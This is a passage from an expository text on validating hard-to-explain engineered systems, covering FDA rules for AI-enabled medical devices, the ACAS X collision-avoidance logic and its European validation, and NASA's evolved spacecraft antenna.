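A manufacturer would struggle to follow the same rules without knowing how its device works. Since the 1990s, the FDA has expected manufacturers to identify hazards "in both normal and fault conditions", and its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) repeats that passage for AI. To list the faults of a pump that delivers a drug into a vein, someone has to know that it contains a motor, a valve and a battery, and what happens to the flow when each one fails. A trial with a few hundred patients might not include a single valve failure.

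Before a manufacturer changes a design, it has to evaluate the effect on the parts and on the whole product, then verify or validate the change as appropriate. In Tartal's example, the Coast Guard device later has to fit into the pocket of a life vest, so the team checks the fit and has personnel try the vest in real conditions. It doesn't need to repeat every earlier test, because a new pocket is unlikely to affect the electronics. That judgement depends on knowing how the parts of the device affect one another. A team without this knowledge would have to repeat all the tests or guess which ones to repeat.

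Inspectors now look closely at this work. King & Spalding's *The QMSR Goes Live and FDA Implements a New Medical Device Inspection* (2026) lists failures that can put an inspection in the most serious category, including having no risk management process and not adequately evaluating design changes before making them. As Tartal summarises them, the clauses require analyses that engineers have normally based on an understanding of the mechanism, but they never explicitly require that understanding.

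### Human factors validation

Devices also harm people when users make mistakes. *Human factors validation* is testing at the end of development in which intended users operate the device so that the manufacturer can find these mistakes. It concentrates on *critical tasks*, which could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. It also checks whether the measures against known risks work, for instance whether nurses notice a warning and respond correctly.

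A human factors test is close to the test that Boeing's assumption about pilots needed. But it is weak, as Boeing's simulator sessions were, if users face a single clear problem in a quiet room when the real device will be one of six beeping at once.

The participants do need to understand some things about the device. A nurse has to know that a pump's display shows millilitres per hour and what the alarm means, but not how the pump measures the flow. The FDA makes a similar distinction for AI devices. It wants evidence that users can correctly receive, interpret and apply the information the device gives them.

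### AI-enabled devices

By 10 July 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, according to TechTarget. Many rely on neural networks, which developers train by adjusting a very large number of internal values until the outputs fit a set of examples. The developers know the training procedure and can inspect every value, but they usually cannot explain in medical terms why the network classifies one scan as cancerous and another as healthy.

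The FDA's 2025 draft guidance acknowledges that many models are opaque and rely on correlations that may not correspond to any plausible biological mechanism. It doesn't require models to be understandable to be approved. Manufacturers should instead describe how they made the model, in enough detail for a competent AI practitioner to produce an equivalent one, and then show how it performs. The practitioner could follow that description without knowing why the model works.

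Testers can still use the recipe to work out what the model might have learned by mistake. Suppose that doctors photographed most melanomas with a ruler beside them and most harmless moles without one. A model could then learn to detect rulers instead of melanomas, and it would still score well on test photographs from the same clinic. FDA therefore recommends that test data come from different sites than the development data, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for clinical validation. Developers should have no access to the test data while they build the model, and the manufacturer should report results separately by sex, age, race, disease type, clinic and brand of equipment, among other things.

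AI developers often use "validation" to mean the stage in which they tune a model and choose the best version. The FDA asks manufacturers not to use the word that way in their applications. A model that has done well on a developer's "validation set" may not have been validated at all in the medical sense.

The draft also warns against two statistical mistakes. The first is relying on a single average. If a device detects 90 of 100 cancers, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 94%. A manufacturer that had set a goal of at least 85% in advance would normally have failed to show that the device met it, because the interval extends below 85%.

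The other mistake comes from software that rejects poor images before the model analyses them. Suppose a skin test receives 1,000 photographs, of which 100 are hard to judge, and the model is right on 95% of the easy ones and half of the hard ones. Its accuracy is 90.5%. If a filter discards the hard photographs as "low quality", the reported accuracy rises to 95%, although the model is no better and 100 patients get no answer. The FDA's remedy is to count all the discarded images as errors and see how much the result changes. In this case, accuracy falls from 95% to 85.5%.

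For tools that assist a doctor, the manufacturer may also have to test the doctor and the model together. In a *reader study*, doctors interpret the same kind of images with and without the device. This can reveal problems that measuring only the model's accuracy would miss, such as doctors ignoring correct warnings or accepting wrong ones.

Evidence gathered before a device is sold can also go out of date. Hospitals replace scanners and their patients change, so performance can decline even if the model stays the same. The FDA recommends a plan for monitoring devices after release. Final guidance from August 2025 also lets manufacturers who want to update a model agree on a plan for specified changes with the FDA in advance. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that manufacturers then don't need a new application for each change the plan covers.

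The broader 2025 guidance was still a draft in October 2026, and even a final version would not be binding. FDA had put finishing it on a second-priority list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency made it a top priority for fiscal 2027.

Generative AI, which produces text or other open-ended output, is harder to test because users can ask it almost anything. In August 2026 the FDA invited comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use it (FDA, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes the FDA paper's central proposal to assess a device somewhat as medical boards assess doctors. The device would first take benchmark tests of knowledge and safety, like board exams. Its manufacturer would then confirm its performance in clinical work,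 for example by running it on real cases without letting it affect care or, for some devices, by conducting a randomised trial. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. The law firm Katten stresses that the paper sets no policy.

An exam tests a small part of what a doctor needs to know, and examiners can infer the rest partly because they have long experience of people who passed it. They have much less experience of what an AI model that passes will get wrong. This difference weakens the comparison with doctors, which has some appeal because nobody inspects a surgeon's neurons before an operation.

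### Missing clinical validation and recalls

Many AI-enabled devices have reached the market with much less evidence than the draft guidance describes. Nearly all of them come through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route does not require a prospective test on people.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) examined whether devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. They matched 950 AI-enabled devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recall events, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. After adjusting for the type of company, the clinical specialty and the period of clearance, they found that the odds of a recall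 were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

About 43% of the recalls happened within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. At least part of this difference arises because many AI devices were so new that any recalls they had were bound to be early.

The link between recalls and missing validation also has several possible explanations. Lee and colleagues used the FDA's public summaries, so they would have missed any study that a company ran but did not report there. Publicly traded companies made about half the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events. These companies may sell more units, and faults are easier to notice in a device that thousands of hospitals use. Some recalls concerned physical hazards that may have been unrelated to AI. A spokesperson for the US health department told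 Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

The size of the effect is uncertain as well. Among 903 AI-enabled devices authorised by August 2024, those with no information on clinical studies had an estimated 1.39 times the recall rate of those with published studies, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may have been no difference. Clinical validation probably prevents some recalls, because it can help manufacturers find diagnostic errors before hospitals do. The recall data alone are weak evidence of this, and they include no comparison between readable and opaque models.

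### London's argument from drugs nobody could explain

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should not require AI to be explainable. He suggests that people who demand explanations have in mind something like structural engineering. A bridge engineer can explain why a beam has a certain thickness because engineers know most of the causes that affect a bridge. Knowledge of the human body is much less complete. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain.

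London also points out that treatments based on plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which researchers hoped would protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements developed cancer and died more often than the control group.

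London concludes that when causal knowledge is poor, careful testing is a better guide than an explanation. Choosing a simpler but less accurate model would then mean missing diseases that the opaque one would have found. This is not an argument for using any model that scores well. London would restrict each system to the specific task for which researchers had validated it, test it on varied data, compare it with standard care in prospective trials, and keep auditing it. *The Allure of Simplicity* calls this a consistency argument, because it holds AI to the same standards of evidence as other treatments, and groups London with Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*. (Whether reliability can replace understanding more generally is a question for later.)

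The usual counterexample is a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. The computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues found that it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. If a hospital had used the ratings to decide whom to admit, it might have sent home some of the patients in most danger. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

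London replies that the network correctly predicted the risk of death under usual care, and that the error would lie in using it for another decision. In the terms of the reference model, the network met its specification, but the environment assumption that patients with a low predicted risk need little care was false. London's reply seems correct, but it doesn't explain how anyone would notice the false assumption. Past records from similar hospitals would have confirmed the network's predictions. A prospective trial of admissions would have exposed the problem, but possibly after some patients had died. Reading a simpler model exposed it at no risk to anyone. A tester could also have found it without examining the network's internals, by entering pairs of records that differed only in asthma, but would have had to think of asthma first.

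The comparison with drugs is weakest when a device moves to a new hospital. Aspirin is the same molecule everywhere, and human bodies are similar enough that a trial in Boston is decent evidence about patients in Chicago, although even drugs work differently in some groups. An image model can depend on the local scanner or on how technicians position patients. Healthcare Brew cites a March 2025 review in the journal *Healthcare*, which found that AI programs with strong clinical data before release "frequently" perform worse in diverse real settings. London's call for varied data and continuing audits partly addresses this problem, but a hospital still needs to know whether it resembles the test sites. If the hospital doesn't know what the model relies on, it can't easily tell which differences matter, so it may have to run its own trial.

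Imperfect explanations might still help doctors. *Post hoc* explanations are approximate accounts that a separate method produces after the model has given its answer, such as a coloured map of the parts of a scan that most affected the answer. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that these can improve users' working understanding and make teams of doctors and AI more accurate. The FDA is more cautious in its draft. It accepts that such tools can be valuable but warns that badly designed ones could significantly mislead users, and it asks manufacturers to validate them. That is consistent with London's view, since an explanation is then justified only if it improves decisions.

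Holding AI to the same standard as drugs would also mean stricter testing requirements. Companies normally have to test a new drug in controlled trials on people before they can sell it, while most AI-enabled devices need no prospective test. MedTech Dive quotes Tinglong Dai, one of Lee's co-authors, as saying that the "vast majority" of the recalled devices had not undergone clinical trials. London's argument could justify using an opaque device only after it had passed such trials.

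## ACAS X: a collision-avoidance logic computed by optimization

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. A computer generated its design by working out which advice to give in each of millions of situations. Airliners almost never come close enough to collide, so the developers could not try the system out in real encounters before relying on it, as a hospital can try out a diagnostic device on patients. They validated it mostly in simulation, and regulators in the United States and Europe now allow airliners to use it.

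### TCAS and its hand-written rules

Congress required the older system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), after collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986 killed a total of 226 people (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, 2012). Large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide must now carry a system of this kind as a backup for air traffic control and pilots' own eyes.

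TCAS sends radio signals to nearby aircraft and uses the replies to estimate their distance, direction and altitude. If one of them might become a threat, pilots hear "Traffic, Traffic". If the danger grows, they get a *resolution advisory*, such as "Climb, Climb", which only ever concerns vertical movement. TCAS selects the advisory in three steps:

1. It assumes that both aircraft will continue in a straight line, and calculates how soon they will pass and how far apart. If both numbers are small, it issues an advisory.
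2. It calculates the effect of a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds, and picks the direction that gives more separation.
3. It picks the gentlest rate of climb or descent that gives enough separation.

These steps are easy to follow, but engineers added many more rules around them. Some compensate for sensor errors or for pilots who don't respond in the standard way. Others determine when to strengthen, weaken or reverse an advisory, and how to handle several aircraft at once.

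In 2002 two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS issued a climb advisory to one crew and a descend advisory to the other, but the first crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. Reversing the other aircraft's advisory would have prevented the collision, but TCAS's rules didn't allow it. This fault had survived in logic that people had written and could read. Engineers later added a remedy for that situation.

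Version 7.1 of TCAS took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained only a few changes, according to *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable Operational Performance* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013). TCAS also gave many unnecessary advisories. More than 80% of the advisories recorded in the US came during normal operations, and about half came when two aircraft were passing 500 feet apart vertically, which was allowed in good visibility. Planned changes to air traffic would bring aircraft closer together and cause more of these advisories.

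The FAA began formal research on a successor to TCAS in 2009, with MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. *Concept of Operations for the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (Castle, 2012) lists the alternatives the agency considered, including another update to TCAS. The FAA chose to have a computer derive the logic because this approach would be the easiest to adapt to new aircraft, sensors and procedures.

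### How the computer fills in the table

The developers give the computer a probabilistic model and a cost function. For any positions and speeds of the two aircraft, and any advisory, the model gives the probability of each situation that could follow a second later. The cost function assigns a number to each event the developers want to avoid, very large for a collision and small for an advisory, a reversal or a sudden change of vertical speed.

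Together they form a *Markov decision process*, a standard way to describe a series of decisions whose results are uncertain. Each possible situation is a *state*, written *s*, and each possible advisory (including none) is an *action*, written *a*. The computer looks for the lowest expected total cost from each state, V(s):

V(s) = the minimum over *a* of [ cost(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

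The sum runs over every possible next state s′, weighted by its probability. The right-hand side also contains V, so the computer must calculate the later costs first. It starts at the moment when the aircraft would pass each other and works backwards one second at a time, a method called *dynamic programming*. The model has up to 10 million states, and there are more possible paths through them than particles in the universe. But the computer never has to list the paths, and in 2012 the calculation took about ten minutes on one thread of a desktop machine. It produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

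A small example, with invented probabilities and a single five-second step, shows how the costs determine the advisory. *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) Overview* (Castle, 2014) lists a cost of 1 for a near mid-air collision and 0.01 for an alert. Suppose two aircraft at almost the same altitude will pass in 30 seconds. Five seconds from now, there is a 70% chance that they will have drifted apart vertically, with ours above, and a 30% chance that they will still be converging.

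| State | No advisory | Climb | Descend | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds left, converging | 20% collision risk: 0.200 | 2% risk + alert: 0.030 | 5% risk + alert: 0.060 | Climb |
| 25 seconds left, drifted apart | 0.1% risk: 0.001 | 0% risk + alert: 0.010 | 3% risk + alert: 0.040 | No advisory |
| 30 seconds left | 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.030 = 0.0097 | 0.5% risk + alert: 0.015 | 1% risk + alert: 0.020 | No advisory |

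The computer fills in the two upper rows first and uses their lowest costs to calculate the bottom row. With 30 seconds left, waiting has the lowest cost. Its collision risk is 0.67%, compared with 0.5% for climbing at once, but it avoids an alert seven times out of ten. If the developers had set the cost of an alert at 0.001, climbing at once would have the lowest cost, at 0.006 compared with 0.007 for waiting. The action the computer selects therefore depends on how the developers chose to weigh alerts against collisions.

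In flight, ACAS X cannot determine exactly which state it is in, because its sensors are imperfect. Every second, it assigns a probability to each state that fits the measurements and uses these probabilities to average the cost of each option. Suppose that, with 25 seconds left, it gives a 90% probability to "drifted apart" and 10% to "converging". The expected cost is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.200 = 0.0209 for no advisory and 0.9 × 0.010 + 0.1 × 0.030 = 0.012 for climbing. ACAS X therefore issues a climb advisory, even though giving no advisory has the lower cost in the more likely state.

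The delay in the example also occurs in the optimized logic. When Kochenderfer and colleagues plotted a simplified version of that logic, they found a small notch where the advisory came later if the aircraft were at nearly the same altitude. This surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, since TCAS has no such delay. The delay makes sense because an early advisory might send the aircraft the wrong way and need reversing, while a short wait may reveal which aircraft will end up higher. Nobody had written the delay as a rule, but the developers could explain it once they saw it.

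### Where human judgement went

With TCAS, people revised the rules. With ACAS X, they revised the costs and models, and the computer produced a new table. They also had to decide how to judge the result. Holland and colleagues used three groups of measures:

- **Safety**: how often aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, which counts as a near mid-air collision.
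- **Operational suitability**: how often the system disturbs normal traffic, especially by telling a pilot to climb or descend when no danger exists.
- **Pilot acceptability**: how often it gives advice that pilots may find confusing or distrust. This includes *reversals*, where "climb" changes to "descend" or the other way round, and *crossings*, where the pilot has to pass through the other aircraft's altitude.

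The team developed nine versions of the logic in fifteen months, before a flight test planned for August 2013. It simulated each version in millions of artificial encounters and in more than 100,000 real encounters that had triggered TCAS advisories around 21 busy US terminal areas.

All nine versions were much safer than TCAS in these simulations, but pilots would probably have disliked the first because it produced nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The first three versions also gave more of the disruptive advisories to climb or descend, even though they gave fewer advisories overall. The team fixed these problems mostly by changing the costs in the optimization.

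| Early problem | Remedy | Ninth version compared with TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| More disruptive climbs and descents than TCAS | A higher cost for any alert, and a new cost that grows with the change in vertical speed | 28% fewer |
| Nearly five times as many reversals | A higher cost for the first reversal and an infinite cost for any later one | About two thirds fewer |
| 54% more crossings | Tuning to encourage crossings only in suitable encounters, such as those where the aircraft approach each other quickly in altitude | 53% fewer |

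These faults resemble the wrong requirements in earlier cases. The computer correctly minimised the cost it was given, but that cost left out or underweighted something that matters to pilots. One remedy is close to a hand-written rule, since an infinite cost forbids a second reversal.

The team examined hundreds of encounters individually, because averages would not have been enough to find and repair the faults. It judged a reversal acceptable only if the other aircraft had manoeuvred after the first advisory and created a new danger. Otherwise, the system should have given better advice at the start. Once someone had identified a bad pattern, the team could describe it in general terms and have a computer search all the encounters for it. The team also drew maps of the logic, with altitude on one axis and time on the other, to see where each advisory would appear.

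The main safety measure is the *risk ratio*, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. For every 1,000 near collisions that would happen with no system, there would be about 36 with TCAS (a risk ratio of 3.60%) and 15 with the ninth version of ACAS X (1.48%). These totals include near collisions that the system itself causes, about 16 with TCAS and 8 with ACAS X.

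The reduction in alerts is less certain. Holland and colleagues give 59% in their abstract and summary table but 50% in the main text, and no difference in definition explains the gap. Castle's 2014 slides give only 30% for what appears to be the same version, in a count that included military aircraft, formation flights and approaches to parallel runways. All three figures are reductions, but their size can depend heavily on which encounters people count.

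The ninth version strengthened its advisories during an encounter 6% more often than TCAS did, even though the team had aimed to match or beat TCAS on every measure. This came from a deliberate preference for starting with gentle advice. TCAS tends to begin with a strong advisory and weaken it later, which it did more than 9,200 times in the recorded encounters, compared with 14 for ACAS X.

Counting reversals and crossings measures acceptability indirectly, since it relies on what pilots had said about TCAS. The team also had people fly with the new logic in a flight deck simulator, and planned further simulations with pilots. Such trials matter for safety as well as comfort, because an advisory can't prevent a collision if the pilot ignores it. Unlike Boeing with MCAS, the ACAS X developers included a range of response times in the model, so the table allows for some slow pilots.

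By 2014 the tuning was partly automatic. A computer searched for better costs in cycles of about 20 minutes, and analysts interrupted it about once a week to review the results and adjust the objectives.

### EUROCONTROL's validation

European air traffic differs from American traffic, so good results in US simulations were not enough for European regulators. EUROCONTROL, an intergovernmental organisation that supports air traffic management across Europe, published the *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* in 2022. The report compares TCAS 7.1 with a later version of ACAS Xa, the variant of ACAS X for airliners.

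EUROCONTROL wrote two programs from the published standard, in different programming languages, and both passed all the tests in the standard. This was only verification, because the programs would also have passed if the table had contained bad advice.

To find out whether the advice was good, EUROCONTROL needed realistic encounters, so it collected 12 million flight hours of radar data from nine countries, mostly from 2015 and 2016. Where the data showed that a crew had received a TCAS advisory, EUROCONTROL removed the advisory's effect from the flight path, because otherwise the simulated aircraft would already be avoiding each other. It then built a statistical model that could generate any number of similar encounters. The safety simulations represented about thirty billion flight hours and took three months of cloud computing.

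| Measure | TCAS 7.1 | ACAS Xa | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio when pilots comply | 4.9% | 3.7% to 4.2% | 16% to 24% lower |
| Risk ratio when both aircraft have a system and one pilot does not comply | 3.9% | 2.1% | About 47% lower |
| Advisories in the recorded radar encounters | 1,624 | 638 | About 60% lower |

When pilots comply, the benefit is larger if the other aircraft broadcasts its satellite-derived position. Even then, the gain is much smaller than the 59% in the American study. Both studies support the claim that ACAS X is safer than TCAS, but they used different encounters and different versions of ACAS X, so the size of the improvement is less certain.

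EUROCONTROL deliberately looked for measures on which the new system did worse, and found several. It compared this to looking for black swans, where a serious search that finds none doesn't prove that none exist, but makes it less likely that any do.

Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, when both aircraft had collision avoidance, TCAS did better than ACAS Xa. The risk ratio was 0.36% with TCAS and 0.40% or 0.46% with ACAS Xa, depending on whether the other aircraft broadcast its position. EUROCONTROL examined the worst encounters and traced the problem to "vertical chases", in which both aircraft climb or descend in the same direction. ACAS Xa sometimes issued a level-off instruction that took one aircraft through the other's altitude and greatly reduced the separation.

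EUROCONTROL weighed this problem against the benefit when a pilot does not comply. The new system was at most 0.1 percentage points worse when pilots followed advisories and 1.8 points better when one did not. It would therefore be safer overall if more than one pilot in 18 failed to follow advisories in such encounters, and studies of real flights suggested that the actual proportion is higher. EUROCONTROL still recommended that designers look for ways to reduce the problem.

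ACAS Xa also gave no corrective advisory in 13 of the 86 very close encounters in the radar data, compared with 2 for TCAS. It therefore failed a criterion, classed as essential by a European research programme, that required advisories in at least 95% of such encounters. Expert working groups accepted the result as part of the trade-off for fewer alerts, because the aircraft were converging very slowly and the simulations showed no substantial effect on collision risk. Their reasoning is plausible, and the criteria were originally meant to guide development, not approval, but the experts made this judgement after seeing the results. The design would have been rejected on this criterion alone, and the experts accepted it because they understood why it had failed.

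ACAS Xa also had smaller disadvantages in encounters with aircraft that had no collision-avoidance system. It caused more large departures from the planned altitude (99 against 71) and more often gave pilots less than five seconds' warning before an advisory (104 against 71). EUROCONTROL concluded that the system was acceptable for Europe, and recommended monitoring it from its introduction and warning crews about the close encounters without advisories.

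### What happens if the encounter model is wrong

One model of the world helps to produce the ACAS X table, and other models supply the encounters used to test it. If these models share a false assumption about the environment, a bad table can pass the tests.

A simplified version of the logic shows how a wrong model can produce a flawed table. Kochenderfer and colleagues first assumed that every pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond. The resulting logic gave no advisory in the last five seconds before a collision, because under that assumption an advisory could not help. A real pilot might respond in three seconds and survive. A simulation in which every pilot also took five seconds would never reveal the mistake. The model for the actual system includes many different response delays.

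Tests exposed an omission in an early version of ACAS X. The developers had left approaches to parallel runways out of the model used for the optimization, because aircraft on such approaches fly close together but are rarely in danger unless somebody makes an error. In these encounters, ACAS X gave about 2,800 more advisories than TCAS, an increase of more than a third. The tests could expose the omission because they included real approaches and a separate model of the procedure. The developers then worked on a special table for parallel runways.

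Testing with several independent sets of encounters is therefore a good defence, but the sets can disagree. ACAS Xa caused 39% more deviations of over 300 feet than TCAS in EUROCONTROL's radar data, but fewer in its artificial encounters. EUROCONTROL trusted the radar data because they were less open to distortion. However, recorded encounters include too few dangerous ones to measure collision risk, so the main safety results have to come from artificial encounters and can't be checked against radar data in the same way.

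A model can also go out of date. EUROCONTROL's previous model relied on data from before 2007 and did not adequately represent encounters like Überlingen. After those data were collected, airliners began to fly higher and descend at different speeds, and the number of navigation points in one control centre's system grew from about 2,000 to nearly 9,000 in ten years. The new model included no predictions of future traffic. EUROCONTROL had also recorded too few encounters among three or more aircraft to model them reliably, so it relied on US tests for those instead of simulating them.

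Errors in how often the model expects an encounter are probably less dangerous than errors in how it expects pilots to behave. If vertical chases are twice as common as the model predicts, the table still has advice for them, although a different balance of penalties might have been better. If pilots respond in a way that the model treats as impossible, the advice may be wrong. EUROCONTROL's simulated pilots either followed a standard response or ignored the advisory, so its results provide little evidence about pilots who hesitate or respond weakly. Designers can guard against some surprises with *stress tests*, which use unusually difficult encounters regardless of how often they occur, but someone still has to think of the kind of encounter to include. In US tests based on Überlingen-type encounters, ACAS Xa was more than three times as safe as TCAS 7.1.

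### Proving when an advisory is safe

Researchers have also applied formal verification to ACAS X, but checking the whole table directly is impractical. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer report in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) that the table divides the possible situations into more than 29 million regions, which produce at least half a trillion cases.

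Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University instead proved general conditions under which an advisory is safe. Suppose ACAS X tells a pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The pilot is supposed to accelerate upwards at at least a quarter of the acceleration of gravity until the aircraft reaches that rate, and then maintain it. Doing only the minimum gives the lowest path that follows the advisory. If that path stays far enough above the other aircraft, every other permitted path does too. The positions and speeds for which this holds form a *safe region*.

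The researchers can describe the regions with formulas and prove them correct using a program called KeYmaera X. The formulas use symbols instead of fixed values for quantities such as the pilot's acceleration, so they can apply to new versions of ACAS X. Engineers can compare the advisories in the table with the formulas. If an advisory keeps the aircraft inside a safe region, engineers know without simulating it that it prevents a near collision under the stated assumptions.

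If an advisory falls outside the safe region, engineers can investigate that specific case, but the table may not be wrong. Perhaps no advisory can guarantee safety in that situation, or a second advisory a few seconds later might still prevent the collision. The researchers therefore also defined regions in which a pilot can safely follow one advisory for a while and then another.

Earlier proofs assumed that the other aircraft flew in a straight line at constant speed, so they did not cover an intruder that turned or began to descend. Cleaveland and colleagues relaxed this assumption by treating the encounter as a game in which the pilot and the intruder decide independently. They proved that, from suitable starting positions, the pilot always has some manoeuvre that avoids a collision, whatever the intruder does within set limits. The limits are necessary because no strategy can guarantee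 escape from a much more agile aircraft.

A proof also cannot show that pilots will follow the advice or find it acceptable. The first version of ACAS X needed changes because of reversals and needless climbs, and a safe region measures neither. So the proofs can strengthen the safety evidence considerably where their assumptions hold, but they can't replace the work on acceptability.

### Approval and use

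The FAA's November 2024 circular, *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, lists ACAS Xa among the systems airlines may use in US airspace, along with three versions of TCAS. Crews see similar displays and get the same kinds of advisory with either system, so their procedures hardly change.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) requires turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kilograms at take-off, or may carry more than 19 passengers, to have either TCAS 7.1 or ACAS Xa. According to FlightGlobal, the rule took effect on 10 March 2025. It follows a change to the international standards that made ACAS Xa an alternative to the older system. Neither authority has required airlines to switch. In 2012, Castle expected that airlines would adopt ACAS X for its benefits, so mandates would be unnecessary.

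Monitoring in service can test some parts of the validation much faster than others. In EUROCONTROL's radar data, TCAS would have produced about one advisory per 7,400 flight hours, so data from a moderately large fleet could soon show whether alerts have fallen by half or more. Near collisions are far rarer, so confirming a reduction in them could take many years. Monitoring should also help find faults in how ACAS Xa tracks other aircraft. EUROCONTROL noted that engineers had tested the tracking with only tens of thousands of flight hours of data, and that two recent tracking faults in TCAS equipment had taken more than a year to detect and correct.

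### What the validators had to understand

The validation relied heavily on understanding the need. The developers had to know that a reversal confuses pilots, that a "level off" advisory is often harmless because the crew already intends to level off, and that an advisory during a normal approach is a nuisance. None of this follows from the mathematics. Where they overlooked or undervalued such a fact, the optimization produced a solution that scored well but was unacceptable in a cockpit.

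They also came to understand the behaviour in detail by studying simulations, maps of the logic and individual encounters. This understanding mattered most when the overall results looked good. The first version had a lower collision risk than TCAS, so a team that checked only that number could have accepted it.

The developers understood the mechanism, though in an unusual way. No one has read and approved every entry in the table, but they knew exactly how the computer had produced it and could explain any single entry by comparing the costs of the alternatives. They used this knowledge to make repairs, since they knew which cost to raise to prevent reversals and why the table performed badly on parallel approaches. Acceptance of ACAS X therefore rested on this understanding as well as on checks. A neural network trained to imitate such a table is somewhat less transparent.

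EUROCONTROL's work comes closer to validation from outside. EUROCONTROL ran the finished logic in simulated traffic and found the weakness in vertical chases by examining the resulting flight paths, which it could have done without knowing the design. Correcting the weakness would have been harder without that knowledge, because it depends on knowing which costs or models to change.

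## An evolved spacecraft antenna and an evolved circuit

Evolutionary search can produce designs that are much harder to explain than the ACAS X table, because it keeps designs that score well regardless of why they do. One such design, a bent-wire antenna, passed its tests and worked in space. Another, a circuit that distinguished between two tones, worked perfectly on the patch of silicon where it evolved but less well a few millimetres away.

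### How evolutionary search works

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidate designs, often random ones. The engineer supplies a *fitness function*, a formula that scores how well each candidate does the job. The algorithm scores every candidate and picks parents, favouring those with better scores. It makes new candidates by copying the parents with small random changes (mutation) or by combining parts of two parents (crossover). Then it repeats the process with the new population, sometimes for thousands of generations.

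The engineer also chooses the *encoding*, the list of numbers or instructions that describes a design and that the algorithm alters. Nobody has to specify how the finished design should work. *On Evolvable Hardware*, a review of the field by Gordon and Bentley, recommends scoring a circuit as a black box, "according to what it does, not how it does it."

### The antenna for Space Technology 5

NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission used three satellites to measure how solar activity affects the Earth's magnetic surroundings. Each satellite was about half a metre across, weighed 25 kilograms, and had one antenna on top and one underneath. Linden, Hornby and colleagues, a team based mainly at NASA's Ames Research Center, evolved an antenna for the mission.

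The main requirement was for *gain*, the strength of an antenna's signal in a given direction. The signal had to be at least as strong as that of an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions (a gain of 0 dBic) everywhere between 40 and 80 degrees from the antenna's axis. The antenna could reflect at most about 0.8% of the power back down the cable at the transmitting frequency and 4% at the receiving frequency. It had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit into a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide.

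The team chose a design with four identical arms and used the algorithm to evolve one of them. Each candidate arm was encoded as a small program for building it. One instruction added a straight piece of wire of a given length, and three others turned the building direction about one of three axes. The program had the form of a tree, so the arm could branch. A computer ran the program, added three copies of the arm so that the four were spaced 90 degrees apart, and simulated the radio waves from the complete antenna.

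The score was the product of three penalties, which the algorithm tried to minimize. The first grew with reflected power, steeply above the permitted limits, more gently just below them, and not at all once reflection was so low that further improvement was unnecessary. The second measured how far the gain, sampled every five degrees, fell short of its target. The third counted the directions in which gain was below the minimum.

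Hornby, Lohn and Linden report in *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (2011) that they also used a second algorithm that encoded each antenna more simply, as a list of numbers. They built the best antenna from each algorithm, and both outperformed the one a contractor had designed by hand.

### A new orbit and a new antenna

While the first evolved antenna was being tested for flight, NASA changed the mission's launch vehicle, which put the satellites into a much lower orbit. The antenna now also needed a gain of at least −5 dBic, about a third of the ideal antenna's strength, in all directions within 40 degrees of its axis. The first antenna still met its original specification, but that specification no longer described what the mission needed.

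The team changed the kind of antenna as well as the score. It knew from the symmetry that an antenna with four identical arms sends no signal straight along its axis, because the contributions of the arms cancel out there. Changing the score alone would not have fixed this.

| | Original orbit | Lower orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Gain 40 to 80 degrees from the axis | At least 0 dBic | At least 0 dBic |
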